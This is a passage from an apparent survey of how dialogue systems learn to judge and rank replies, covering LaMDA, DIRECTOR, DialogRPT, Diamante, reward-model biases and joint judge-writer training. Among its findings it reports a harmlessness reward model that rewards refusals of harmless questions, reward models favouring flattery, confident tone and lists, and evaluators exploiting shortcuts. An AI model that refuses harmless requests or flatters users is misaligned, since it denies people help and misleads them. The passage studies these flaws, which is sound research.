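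Shen and colleagues report that the ranker did better when it learned only from the generator's own candidates than when the recorded answer served as the positive example. At reply time, a ranker chooses only among the generator's candidates, so training on recorded answers may teach it to recognize human writing instead of comparing those candidates. Diamante uses human replies as the winners in most of its preference pairs, but the result may not apply there because its annotators often kept or lightly revised the model's suggestions, so the winning replies are closer to the model's own writing.

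The summarisation results allow a rough comparison between two kinds of joint training. BRIO, an earlier system, trains one network both to write summaries and to rank them, while JGR trains two networks in turns. On a set of news articles, BRIO's average word-overlap score was 38.53 and JGR's, with reranking, was 38.57, so the two methods performed about equally well on this task. When Shen and colleagues started JGR's generator from BRIO, the score rose to 39.59, so the methods can be combined.

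### One network that learns to rate, then to write

Thoppilan and colleagues trained one network, LaMDA, to generate and evaluate replies, teaching it the two skills in sequence. They wrote the ratings as text so that the network could learn them through next-token prediction, which it was already trained to do. It therefore needed no added output layer for scores. A training example consists of the conversation, a marker, the reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. The loss applies only to the final digit. To score a new reply, the program appends the name of the quality and takes the probability that the next token is the desired digit.

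Crowdworkers supplied the ratings, based on 6,400 conversations they held with LaMDA for quality and 8,000 for safety. Five other workers judged whether each reply in the first set was sensible, specific and interesting, and it scored 1 on each quality that at least three of them said it had. A reply that wasn't sensible got 0 for the other two qualities, and one that wasn't specific got 0 for interestingness.

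When LaMDA replies, the program first discards every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The weight of 3 on sensibleness helps prevent LaMDA from choosing replies that are striking but make little sense. Suppose "That's nice." has predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, and an odd joke about the dog has 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40. The joke would score higher with equal weights (1.30 to 1.10), but the flat reply scores higher with LaMDA's weights (3.00 to 2.30). A curious question with 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30 scores higher than both, at 3.85. Thoppilan and colleagues chose LaMDA's weights because they worked well on all their measures.

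After learning to rate, LaMDA learned to write from dialogue filtered by its own ratings. Together, these steps changed the largest version, with 137 billion parameters, a good deal:

| Version with 137 billion parameters | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% |

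The gains look even larger compared with the effect of model size. A fully fine-tuned LaMDA with two billion parameters scored higher on all four measures than the untuned version with 137 billion.

But this comparison changes three things at once. The untuned model sampled 16 replies and picked one by its probability and length. The tuned model had a safety filter, a ranking based on human ratings, and a generator retrained on the filtered dialogue. Any one of the three could account for most of the improvement. The comparison also lacks a separate evaluator of similar size, so LaMDA's scores cannot show what effect sharing a network had.

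They also don't show whether LaMDA lost some of its ability to rate replies while learning to write them. The tuned model's replies improved, but they could have done so even if its ratings became somewhat less accurate. Comparing the accuracy of the ratings before and after the retraining would answer the question. LaMDA also wasn't trained purely in sequence. In a later stage, which taught it to look up facts, it learned to predict both the quality of a reply and the kind of action to take next in the same run.

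### One network that learns both at once

DIRECTOR, the Meta system with two output layers on a shared core, comes closest to a controlled test of joint training. One layer gives the usual probability of each possible next token. The other, a classifier, predicts the probability that the text belongs to the desirable class if that token comes next. Arora and colleagues alternated batches of ordinary text, which trained the language model, with batches of text labelled desirable or undesirable, which trained the classifier. Both kinds of batch updated the core.

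At each step of a reply, the program combines the two layers:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(\text{desirable} \mid x_t)^{\gamma}$$

$P_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the token $x_t$, $P_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's value for it, $\gamma$ sets the classifier's weight, and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a user insults the chatbot, and the next token can begin either an insult, with probability 0.6, or an apology, with probability 0.4. The classifier gives these two options 0.1 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.14 for the insult and 0.86 for the apology. In the safety experiments, Arora and colleagues used $\gamma = 5$ when generating replies, which would make the apology about 39,000 times as likely as the insult. They used $\gamma = 1$ for contradictions.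 A higher $\gamma$ made replies safer but steadily lowered their quality.

The first test used abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions as the user's messages. The original generator, a chatbot with 400 million parameters trained on Reddit, tended to answer abuse with abuse. A second test used conversations in which chatbots often contradict themselves. In both, a classifier judged the replies:

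| System | How the evaluator works | Safe replies | Replies without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | No evaluator | 60.7% | 77.0% |
| Reranker | Separate network, scores finished replies | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| FUDGE | Separate network, guides each token | 62.8% | 88.0% |
| PACER | Separate network, guides each token and reranks | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| DIRECTOR, frozen core | One layer on the generator's core, guides each token | 77.5% | 91.4% |
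| DIRECTOR, joint training | One layer on the shared core, guides each token | 90.3% | 92.1% |

DIRECTOR's lead of almost 16 points over the reranker on safety may not come entirely from joint training, because DIRECTOR also uses its evaluator differently. The evaluator guides the choice of every token, so DIRECTOR can avoid an insult from the first word and produce a reply that the original generator would hardly ever have produced.

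The main text of the DIRECTOR paper describes the classifier that judged the replies as independent, but according to an appendix, the reranker used the same classifier to choose its replies in the safety test. This should have favoured the reranker, yet it still failed on a quarter of the messages. If it always picked the candidate with the best score, then none of its candidates for those messages was acceptable.

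The frozen-core version is the cleaner test. It steers every token in the same way as the jointly trained model and has the same number of parameters. It differs only in that the classifier's layer is trained last, on the frozen core. This is the strictest form of sequential training, because training the classifier cannot degrade the network's ability to generate responses.

Joint training adds 12.8 points on safety over the frozen-core version. That version had already gained 16.8 points over the original generator, so more than half of DIRECTOR's total safety gain doesn't depend on joint training. On contradictions, the frozen-core version gains 14.4 points and joint training adds only 0.7. Arora and colleagues got a bigger improvement on contradictions from a small change to the classifier's loss. Each labelled text provides a label for only one possible token at each position, so they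 trained the values for all the other tokens towards 0.5. This raised the result from 92.1 to 94.2 per cent on contradictions, and from 90.3 to 93.3 per cent on safety.

Arora and colleagues do not explain why joint training helps so much with safety and so little with contradictions. One possibility is that a language model must already keep track of what a speaker has said to predict what comes next, so the frozen core has most of what a classifier needs to detect a contradiction. Training on Reddit may do less to teach a model to separate rude replies from polite ones, since both are common there. If so, joint training should help most when the evaluator has to learn a distinction that ordinary conversations don't teach.

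A third test, on repetition, used a different language model, GPT-2. The score roughly counts repeated tokens in a text, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 74.8, DIRECTOR with a frozen core scored 34.3, and DIRECTOR with joint training scored 22.9 or 25.3, depending on how repetitions were marked in the training data. Joint training helped here too, but a simple rule that stops GPT-2 from using the same three-token sequence twice scored 21.0 without any training.

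Even the frozen-core test has a flaw, because freezing the core leaves the evaluator with a single trainable layer. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor results to a weaker classifier. In early experiments, giving the classifier extra layers of its own improved its accuracy but used more memory and reduced speed. The test therefore shows that an evaluator needs more than one trainable layer to learn safety well, but not that it has to share those layers with the generator. A separate network of the same size, steering every token of an unchanged generator, might do just as well.

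FUDGE and PACER, which steer token choice with a separate network of 300 million parameters, give some idea of how separate training would work. Both do much worse than DIRECTOR on safety, though PACER comes within 0.6 points of it on contradictions. But they adjust only the ten most probable tokens at each step, because running a second network on the whole vocabulary would take too long. If all ten begin rude replies, no better token is available. DIRECTOR can score every token at once. This advantage is partly one of efficiency and doesn't prove that the shared core evaluates replies more accurately.

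The safety results were similar with a larger, three-billion-parameter generator. The original model gave safe replies 56.1 per cent of the time, the reranker 66.6 per cent, PACER 71.4 per cent and DIRECTOR 86.2 per cent. This experiment did not include a frozen-core version.

People also compared DIRECTOR with the original generator on 150 of the abusive messages. They judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71 per cent) and 54 of the original's (36 per cent) safe. The classifier had labelled 90 and 61 per cent of their replies safe on the full test set, so it appears to be more lenient than people. The ranking of the two systems is the same, but the exact percentages in the table are less reliable. This check did not include the reranker or the frozen-core version.

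Joint training made DIRECTOR slightly worse at predicting text in some experiments, but this hardly affected its replies in ordinary conversations. Their word overlap with human replies was 0.156 for the safety version, 0.157 for the version with the frozen core and 0.159 for the original. Arora and colleagues noticed that the safe replies could be generic or off-topic. Such replies may be a sensible way to answer abuse but would work poorly in friendly conversation, and none of the three tests measured how engaging the replies were.

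### What happens when people talk to the systems

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, compared DIRECTOR with reranking in live conversations. They asked 152 people what they would like a chatbot to help with and collected 1,108 tasks, such as finding healthy recipes and choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then talked to chatbots about these tasks, marked each reply as satisfactory or not, and gave a rating out of five at the end. The conversations could be on any topic, but each had a goal, so they were not quite chit-chat.

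The two methods learned from the same satisfactory-or-not marks. For reranking, a separate network of 311 million parameters learned to predict the marks and picked among the chatbot's candidates. DIRECTOR learned them in its second output layer. Xu and colleagues tried both methods on two chatbots of about three billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which can search the internet:

| Chatbot | Method | Good replies | Final rating |
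|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| BlenderBot 2 | Reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 |
| BlenderBot 2 | DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 |
| SeeKeR | No feedback | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| SeeKeR | Reranking | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| SeeKeR | DIRECTOR | 55.5% | 3.48 |

DIRECTOR produced more good replies than reranking with both chatbots, by 1.7 and 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that DIRECTOR works better, and suggest that this is because it can guide the generator to better replies. But they tested the two methods for statistical significance only against the chatbots without feedback, not against each other. In the final ratings, DIRECTOR was 0.07 ahead with BlenderBot 2 and 0.07 behind with SeeKeR. Replacing BlenderBot 2 with SeeKeR made a far bigger difference to the share of good replies, about 16 points, than replacing reranking with DIRECTOR.

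As in the safety test, the small lead could come from joint training, token-by-token steering, or both, but this time there was no frozen-core version to help separate their effects. If steering explains any of the lead, joint training added less than two points in these conversations.

The study also tried something close to LaMDA's retraining step. The separate evaluator picked the best of several candidate replies for each training conversation, and the generator was then trained on those replies. With BlenderBot 2, the share of good replies rose from 33.2 to 36.4 per cent, about as much as with reranking, but the final rating fell from 3.09 to 2.83. On this evidence, training the generator on the evaluator's choices is not clearly better than just using the evaluator to rerank replies. LaMDA's case differs because its evaluator filtered existing conversations instead of the model's own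 replies.

DIRECTOR did best when it had more than one kind of feedback. Crowdworkers rated replies as satisfactory or not. When a reply was poor, they could also say what had gone wrong and supply a better search query, point to the useful part of the search results or write a better reply. Training on these corrections alone produced good replies 42.0 per cent of the time with BlenderBot 2 and 56.7 per cent with SeeKeR. When DIRECTOR's language model learned from the corrections and its classifier from the ratings, the figures rose to 47.0 and 59.1 per cent.

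This result is promising for training on both kinds of data together, but the human test had no version that combined the same corrections with a separate reranker. The automatic tests included a similar system, which added a reranker to a generator trained on people's improved replies. It usually scored lower than the full DIRECTOR on word overlap with good replies, but it scored higher on unfamiliar tasks with BlenderBot 2, 18.0 to 16.0.

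Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeat the figures from the earlier experiment in *BlenderBot 3*, which describes Meta's next chatbot, a model with up to 175 billion parameters. They did not run the experiment again. The version Meta released to the public learned from the crowdworkers' corrections but did not use DIRECTOR.

BlenderBot 3 relied on a separate classifier for safety. BlenderBot 2's generator had been trained to avoid unsafe replies, but Shuster and colleagues dropped this approach because their evaluations indicated that a separate classifier was safer and kept the chatbot engaging. The evaluations they cite are from 2020, two years before DIRECTOR, so they aren't direct evidence against it. A separate classifier can also check the user's messages, and BlenderBot 3 changes the subject if either side of the conversation looks unsafe. Shuster and colleagues still expected to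 use DIRECTOR in the next release, once they had collected enough conversations with the public to train it.

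## What does the evaluator learn from human preference data?

Engineers train an evaluator on records of what people did with a reply, such as clicking on it, editing it or rating it. These records only partly reflect preference. The evaluator can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts them, which may include length, a confident tone or signs that a person wrote the reply, even where these have little to do with how good the reply is.

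### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What it measures | What it can confuse with preference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several suggestions | Which reply a person would send | Saving effort, or the weakness of the other suggestions |
| Editing or rewriting a suggestion | What a person thought was missing | The mere fact that a person wrote it |
| Rating a named quality | One part of a good reply | A simple habit that satisfies the definition |
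| Voting between two replies | Which reply a person likes better after reading both | Length, formatting and confident tone |
| Upvoting or answering a comment | How a crowd reacted | Timing, visibility and the size of the audience |

Diamante uses the first two kinds. Its annotators choose replies to send, which may not be the replies they would most like to receive. Since each annotator apparently writes for both speakers, some may pick the reply that makes their next line easy to write. They can send only one reply, so if two of the seven suggestions ask good questions about the frightened dog, at least one counts as a losing reply.

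LaMDA uses ratings of named qualities, which Lu and colleagues avoided because they are expensive to collect and raters find it hard to agree on them. An evaluator can also learn a shortcut for a named quality. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores to refusals, even when the question was "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second reward model, which was not used in the training, penalised the same refusals.

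People seem to agree more when they choose between two texts than when they score each one. In *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, Zhou and Xu (2020) had 20 graduate students judge machine-written text. Agreement between the students (kappa) was 0.53 when they scored texts out of five and 0.76 when they compared texts in pairs. Ziegler and colleagues had already switched from scores to comparisons for much the same reason.

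### What Reddit votes measure

Researchers can collect upvotes at almost no cost because the public has already supplied them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, built 133 million training pairs from Reddit and used them to train a set of evaluators called DialogRPT. Three of the evaluators predict how many direct replies a comment will get, how long the longest exchange after it will be, and how far its upvotes will exceed its downvotes.

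Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality because early comments get more attention than late ones, and a dull comment in a popular forum can get more votes than a good one in a quiet forum. Gao and colleagues therefore compared only comments that answered the same message within an hour of each other, and they required the winner to lead by a set margin. They used comments with more downvotes than upvotes only as the losers in these comparisons.

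They then tested how often each method could tell which of two comments had received the stronger reaction:

| Method | More direct replies | Longer exchange | More net upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 75.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |
| Length of the comment | 59.5% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Probability under a dialogue generator | 51.3% | 50.8% | 48.8% |

DialogRPT had clearly learned more than to score long comments highly. The generator's probability predicted human preferences at close to chance, which is further evidence that likelihood is a poor evaluator.

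Some of what DialogRPT learned applies only to public forums, though. Of five replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), it scored "Me too!" lowest on all three measures, a judgment that is useful in any conversation. But "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" got the highest score for direct replies, and "anyone" would be an odd word in a conversation between two people.

To see how Reddit reactions relate to preference, Gao and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. They then found the weighted sum of the three scores that best matched these judgements. Net upvotes got a weight of 1.0, the length of the exchange 0.48, and the number of direct replies −0.50. Gao and colleagues take the negative weight to mean that people prefer replies that do not address too broad an audience. It could partly be an artefact, since the number of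 direct replies and the length of the exchange are closely correlated (0.86), and a negative weight on one can offset a positive weight on the other.

The weighted sum matched people's judgements on 62.9 per cent of the pairs. When Gao and colleagues multiplied it by the score of a fourth evaluator, trained to tell real comments from fake ones, agreement rose to 79.2 per cent. Learning to recognise human writing therefore seems to help an evaluator rank machine-written replies, which matters for Diamante.

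### Does Diamante's evaluator just recognise human writing?

People revised or wrote 82 per cent of the winning replies in Diamante's data, so the evaluator could separate most winners from PLATO-XL's losing suggestions by learning how the annotators' writing differs from the model's. When the evaluator is in use, however, all the candidates come from the same model.

The random replies in the training data limit this shortcut. They come from the same dataset, so people apparently revised or wrote most of them too, yet the evaluator has to score them below PLATO-XL's suggestion. An evaluator that only recognised human writing would rank the random reply higher, so the trained evaluator also has to check whether a reply fits the conversation.

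An evaluator can make the loss very small by recognizing whether a reply fits the conversation and whether a person wrote it, without learning which replies are engaging. Suppose it gives a reply 6 points for fitting the conversation and 3 points for being written by a person. The annotator's reply gets 9, a suggestion that fits gets 6, and a random human reply gets 3. The gaps between the three pairs are 3, 6 and 3, and the preference loss is about 0.033, compared with 0.693 for equal scores.

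Gao and colleagues' results show what each contrast teaches. They trained one evaluator to tell real replies from random comments, and another on both random comments and replies generated by DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit:

| Fakes used in training | Prefers real reply to random comment | Prefers real reply to machine-written one | Picks the human comment with more net upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
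| Random comments | 84.3% | 41.3% | 52.2% |
| Random comments and DialoGPT replies | 86.4% | 88.0% | 52.2% |

The evaluator trained with random comments learned to recognise relevance and little else. It preferred the machine-written reply more often than the human one, presumably because DialoGPT stays close to the topic. An evaluator also trained with machine-written fakes preferred the human reply 88 per cent of the time, so the difference between human and machine writing is easy to learn, at least with a chatbot from 2019. Neither evaluator was much better than chance at picking the more popular of two human comments.

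The shortcut doesn't work when the annotator sent a suggestion unchanged, because PLATO-XL then wrote both the preferred and the rejected responses. These cases make up 18 per cent of the utterances, or about 15,000 in the training set, and provide up to 75,000 comparisons over all of training.

The dataset could provide more preference data. An annotator who revises a suggestion has presumably first picked the best of the seven, and so preferred the unedited draft to six other machine-written replies. Lu and colleagues' loss does not use this choice, and sometimes uses the draft as the losing reply. Revisions make up 41 per cent of the utterances, so including these choices would more than triple the number of utterances with a human choice between machine-written replies. This would need no new annotation if the interface recorded which suggestion the annotator clicked.

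Diamante's two ranking tests do little to rule out that the evaluator merely detects human writing, because such a detector would do well on both. The evaluator is not a perfect detector, since it picked out the annotator's reply 54.4 per cent of the time and a perfect one would have done so at least 81 per cent of the time. But some edits are so light that even a good detector would miss them.

The tests in which people judged Diamante's own replies are more relevant because every candidate was machine-written. If the evaluator were useless for ranking such replies, the jointly trained model's lead in these tests would have to come entirely from better generation.

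The DuSinc experiment is harder to interpret because the jointly trained model won there too, although its training pairs contained no human choices between suggestions. Either joint training improved the generator, or recognising human writing is a useful skill for an evaluator. DialogRPT's rise from 62.9 to 79.2 per cent supports the second explanation, since it involved no change to a generator. However, Gao and colleagues used only highly rated comments as the human examples when they trained against DialoGPT, so their fourth evaluator may also have learned something about popularity. *Proto* (2021), a later dialogue system, reranked its replies with this human-likeness scorer and none of DialogRPT's others.

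The shortcut may therefore do more good than harm while a generator still makes obvious mistakes, because the candidate that looks most human is probably also the one without a contradiction or a clumsy sentence. It would no longer help once all 20 candidates look human. Lu and colleagues could check this with their existing test set, where annotators sent a suggestion unchanged about 1,365 times. If the evaluator picked that suggestion out of the seven much more often than one time in seven, it would have learned something about preference beyond who wrote the reply.

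Zhou and Xu had noticed the same problem two years before Diamante. Their evaluator reads two texts and classifies the first as better, worse or about equal. Much of its training data came from assuming that human text beats machine text and that two samples from the same source are equal. They pointed out that this data labels every pair of machine-written texts a tie, although comparing such texts is the evaluator's whole purpose. They therefore added pairs in which a later version of a generator beats an earlier one, along with a small set of human judgements. Removing one ingredient at a time changed how well the evaluator's ranking of dialogue models matched people's:

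| Version of the evaluator | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Full version | 0.764 |
| Without later-beats-earlier pairs | 0.728 |
| Without human-beats-machine pairs | 0.697 |
| Without human judgements | 0.602 |
| Without the option of a tie | 0.557 |

Human judgements mattered most of the three sources of data, although removing the tie option hurt performance more. Without any human judgements, the evaluator still reached a correlation of 0.602, compared with 0.541 for ADEM, an earlier evaluator trained on human marks. An evaluator can learn much from assumed preferences, as the DuSinc result also suggests, but real preferences provide information that assumed ones lack.

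### Length, flattery and confidence

Collecting votes between two machine-written replies removes the human-writing shortcut but leaves others. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote replies to add it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

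The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, but people also liked lists, and the two differed on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. They differed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Jargon and lists are rare in chit-chat, but vagueness is a serious problem there, since the evaluator could give vague replies such as "That's nice" high scores.

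Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these biases to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. These preferences are modest, but the reward models appear to have amplified them. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

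By contrast, the reward models chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, which was about 50 per cent of the time. The general-purpose models chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A reward model that sometimes chooses flattery may therefore be reproducing its raters' preferences quite accurately. Better data would not stop it from choosing the flattering reply to the dog owner if enough raters like flattery.

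Attempts to correct a bias can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem alongside a correct one. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one.

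All five models also favoured a confident tone. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. Their scores also depended on how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. These tests used questions with correct answers, so the effects may not be the same size in chit-chat. But the human-writing shortcut depends on sensitivity to a model's style, and the lower-ranked reply in most of Diamante's pairs has PLATO-XL's style.

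Biases are hard to remove one at a time because they are connected. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so training an evaluator to prefer short replies might also make it favour agreement. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in a training run, flattery did not change significantly, but the generator's replies became more confident and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent.

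### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some disagreement because it predicts the probability of a choice. Engineers usually keep only the majority vote, which treats the minority as mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether that is reasonable in two collections of requests to language models. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. After excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's.

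Most of these disagreements were matters of taste. Differences in how much detail raters preferred contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Errors in the replies, which one rater might notice and another miss, contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

The reward models did not reflect this disagreement among raters. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined marks scored two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 points when raters had strong and opposite preferences. On MultiPref, a widely used reward model from Skywork, an AI developer, gave the higher-scoring reply an average 76 per cent chance of winning when most raters had called the pair a tie, compared with 84 per cent when they agreed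 on a winner.

Some disagreement is noise, however. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared two reward models trained on dialogues from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. One learned from all the pairs and the other only from pairs that the researchers classed as robust. The generator trained with the second reward model did better, although that reward model had learned from less data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which researchers should fix, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, which they should record.

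Chit-chat probably has a lot of the second kind. One dog owner may love the gushing reply and another may find it tiresome. Diamante's data cannot show how common this is, because only one annotator chose the reply at each turn. Its loss also doesn't allow for ties, so it pushes the scores of two equally good suggestions apart whenever an annotator sends one of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply, which made it better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

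### Why a more accurate evaluator may not help more

Researchers usually test an evaluator on pairs of replies held out of training and report how often it ranks the reply that people preferred higher. This accuracy is an average over all the pairs, but reranking depends only on which reply comes first. Suppose an evaluator always ranks 20 candidates perfectly except that it puts the worst one at the top. It gets 171 of the 190 pairs right, an accuracy of 90 per cent, but reranking with it always returns the worst reply.

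In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between the evaluator's scores also matters. Suppose one evaluator scores two replies 0.2 and 0.1, and another scores them 2 and 1. Both rank the replies the same way, so they have the same accuracy on this pair. If the replies are equally probable under the starting model and the KL penalty coefficient is β = 0.1, the best policy under the first evaluator makes the higher-scoring reply about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Under the second, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The generator can therefore stay almost unchanged when the gaps are small and collapse onto a single reply when they are large.

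Held-out pairs may also come from different models than the one the evaluator will be used with. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures accuracy separately on replies from the generator being trained and on replies from other sources. It also measures how widely the scores vary across the generator's replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit of fixed test sets by constructing cases in which the same reward model, with the same test results, leads to real improvement in one starting generator and harm in another. Adding more measures to the test would not distinguish these cases, even if its designers knew the true quality of every reply, because the outcome depends on what the generator later writes.

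*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' accuracy on a benchmark with their usefulness for training generators by reinforcement learning. The benchmark could identify the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced generators of about the same quality. The match between reward model and generator mattered more than the score. Results dropped significantly when the two started from different models or when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the generator. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to help a generator that started from a different model.

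This supports Diamante's design, because its generator and evaluator both start from PLATO-XL and learn from the same conversations. But it does not justify sharing one network, since a separate evaluator could also start from PLATO-XL.

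## Does learning to judge replies improve the writing of them, and the reverse?

If writing and judging draw on the same knowledge, training on one should improve the other. The evidence is stronger that writing helps judging. An evaluator that keeps training on writing while it learns to score replies becomes more accurate, and one of the experiments that found this used chit-chat. Training on judging has also improved writing, but mainly in maths and in questions about images. A fair test of either effect needs judgments from people or from another model, since a model that learns from its own judgments may only repeat its mistakes.

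### From judging to writing

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models only to criticise answers and then tested how well they wrote their own. GPT-4o wrote critiques of existing answers, some possibly wrong, to 50,000 questions, mostly in maths. The model learned to reproduce each critique *k* from the question *x* and the answer *y* by maximising $\log p_\theta(k \mid x, y)$. For comparison, another copy of the model learned to imitate GPT-4o's own answers to the questions.

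A maths model with seven billion parameters averaged 37.8 per cent on six maths tests before training, 50.4 after learning to imitate answers and 57.1 after learning to critique them instead. Training on critiques also beat training on the best imitation data for two other models, by 3.5 and 10.4 points. A set of shorter critiques still gave 55.2, so the advantage does not come from longer training texts. On MT-Bench, which marks answers to general questions out of ten, the critique-trained model scored 6.49 and the imitation-trained one 5.38.

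The model may have learned more from the critiques than how to judge, though, since a critique that explains a mistake in a calculation also shows how to do the calculation. It also did not become a reliable judge of its own work. When Wang, Yue and Chen had it criticise and revise its answers, it missed real errors, flagged correct steps as wrong, and did worse than when it answered directly.

They also tried teaching the same network both skills, using 50,000 ordinary answers from another maths dataset:

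| Training | Average on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| Critiques only | 57.1 |
| Critiques and answers mixed | 54.8 |
| Critiques, then answers | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 49.7 |

Training a model jointly to judge and write answers worked better than training it on the two tasks in turn, but training it only to judge worked better still. Wang, Yue and Chen suspect that the two objectives conflict, although the answers may just have been less useful training data.

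Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to judge answers to questions about images. Given a question and two answers, the model had to reason in writing and then name the better answer. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on matching a label from a person or a GPT model, and the rest on using the right format. The 40,000 training pairs came with explanations by GPT, which they removed so that the model would have to produce its own reasoning.

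After practice at judging, the model's average over a large set of benchmarks rose from 54.28 to 57.38. Two of those benchmarks test judging. On the other 22, which test answering, the average rose from 53.4 to 56.4, so the model also improved at answering. ThinkLite, a model with the same starting point that had practised answering questions, averaged 56.7 on those 22 tests. Practice at judging therefore helped almost as much as practice at answering. Giving ThinkLite the judging practice as well raised its average to 57.6.

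Some of this gain may come from practice at reasoning rather than at judging. The model improved by 8.5 points on a test of visual maths, one of its largest gains, but by only 0.2 on a general test of image understanding. Prompting the original model to reason before answering hardly changed its average score. However, ThinkLite, which was trained to reason about questions rather than preferences, gained about as much as the model trained to judge. Three other models trained to reason about such questions gained less, but their data and methods differed, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from judging. Chit-chat usually requires less step-by-step reasoning than a geometry problem, so the benefit there could be smaller.

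### PrefMind: learning to judge and write together

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, trained a model to judge and write in the same run. Their system, PrefMind, has a Generator and a Critic, which start as copies of one model but have separate weights. It works with images, so a typical case might be a photo of a dog under a sofa, a question about what to do, and two replies, one of which a person preferred. Training goes through four steps:

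1. The Critic writes a short critique of the two replies and chooses one.
2. The Generator reads the critique but not the choice, writes a correction and makes its own choice.
3. The Critic reads the correction, again without the choice, and chooses a second time.
4. If the Generator's choice and the Critic's second choice both match the human label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred reply. The Critic then compares the new version with the old one, without knowing which is which, and its choice determines the reward for writing.

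Each choice in the first three steps earns +1 if it matches the human label and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the Critic first picks a gushing reply when the person preferred a curious one. If the Generator picks the curious reply and the Critic then switches to it, each earns 1.5. If the Critic starts with the right choice and switches to the wrong one after reading the correction, it gets −2, and the Generator gets −1 even if its own choice was right. A choice earns an extra point if it is correct regardless of which reply comes first.

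The judging is trained on human labels, but no person judges the rewritten reply. Zou and colleagues also assume some of the labels. In the 9,369 of 39,369 training pairs that combine a safe reply with an unsafe one, they treat the safe reply as preferred.

The Generator's loss combines the judging and writing losses as $(1-\beta)L_{\text{judge}} + \beta L_{\text{write}}$, with β set to 0.75. Cases that fail the test in step 4 go into a queue and return in later batches, where they make up about a fifth of a batch.

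Zou and colleagues trained models with two, four and eight billion parameters. They measured judging accuracy on seven collections of preference pairs, and writing on eight measures of safety, open-ended help and general ability with images. GPT-4.1 marked the writing where a benchmark needed a judge. They also trained a direct version, in which the Generator answers the user's message without seeing the discussion or the preferred reply:

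| Parameters | Version | Generator's judging accuracy | Average writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Before training | 56.4% | 56.9 |
| 2 billion | Direct | 64.8% | 58.7 |
| 2 billion | PrefMind | 64.5% | 59.3 |
| 4 billion | Before training | 69.3% | 70.9 |
| 4 billion | Direct | 72.2% | 73.0 |
| 4 billion | PrefMind | 72.6% | 73.3 |
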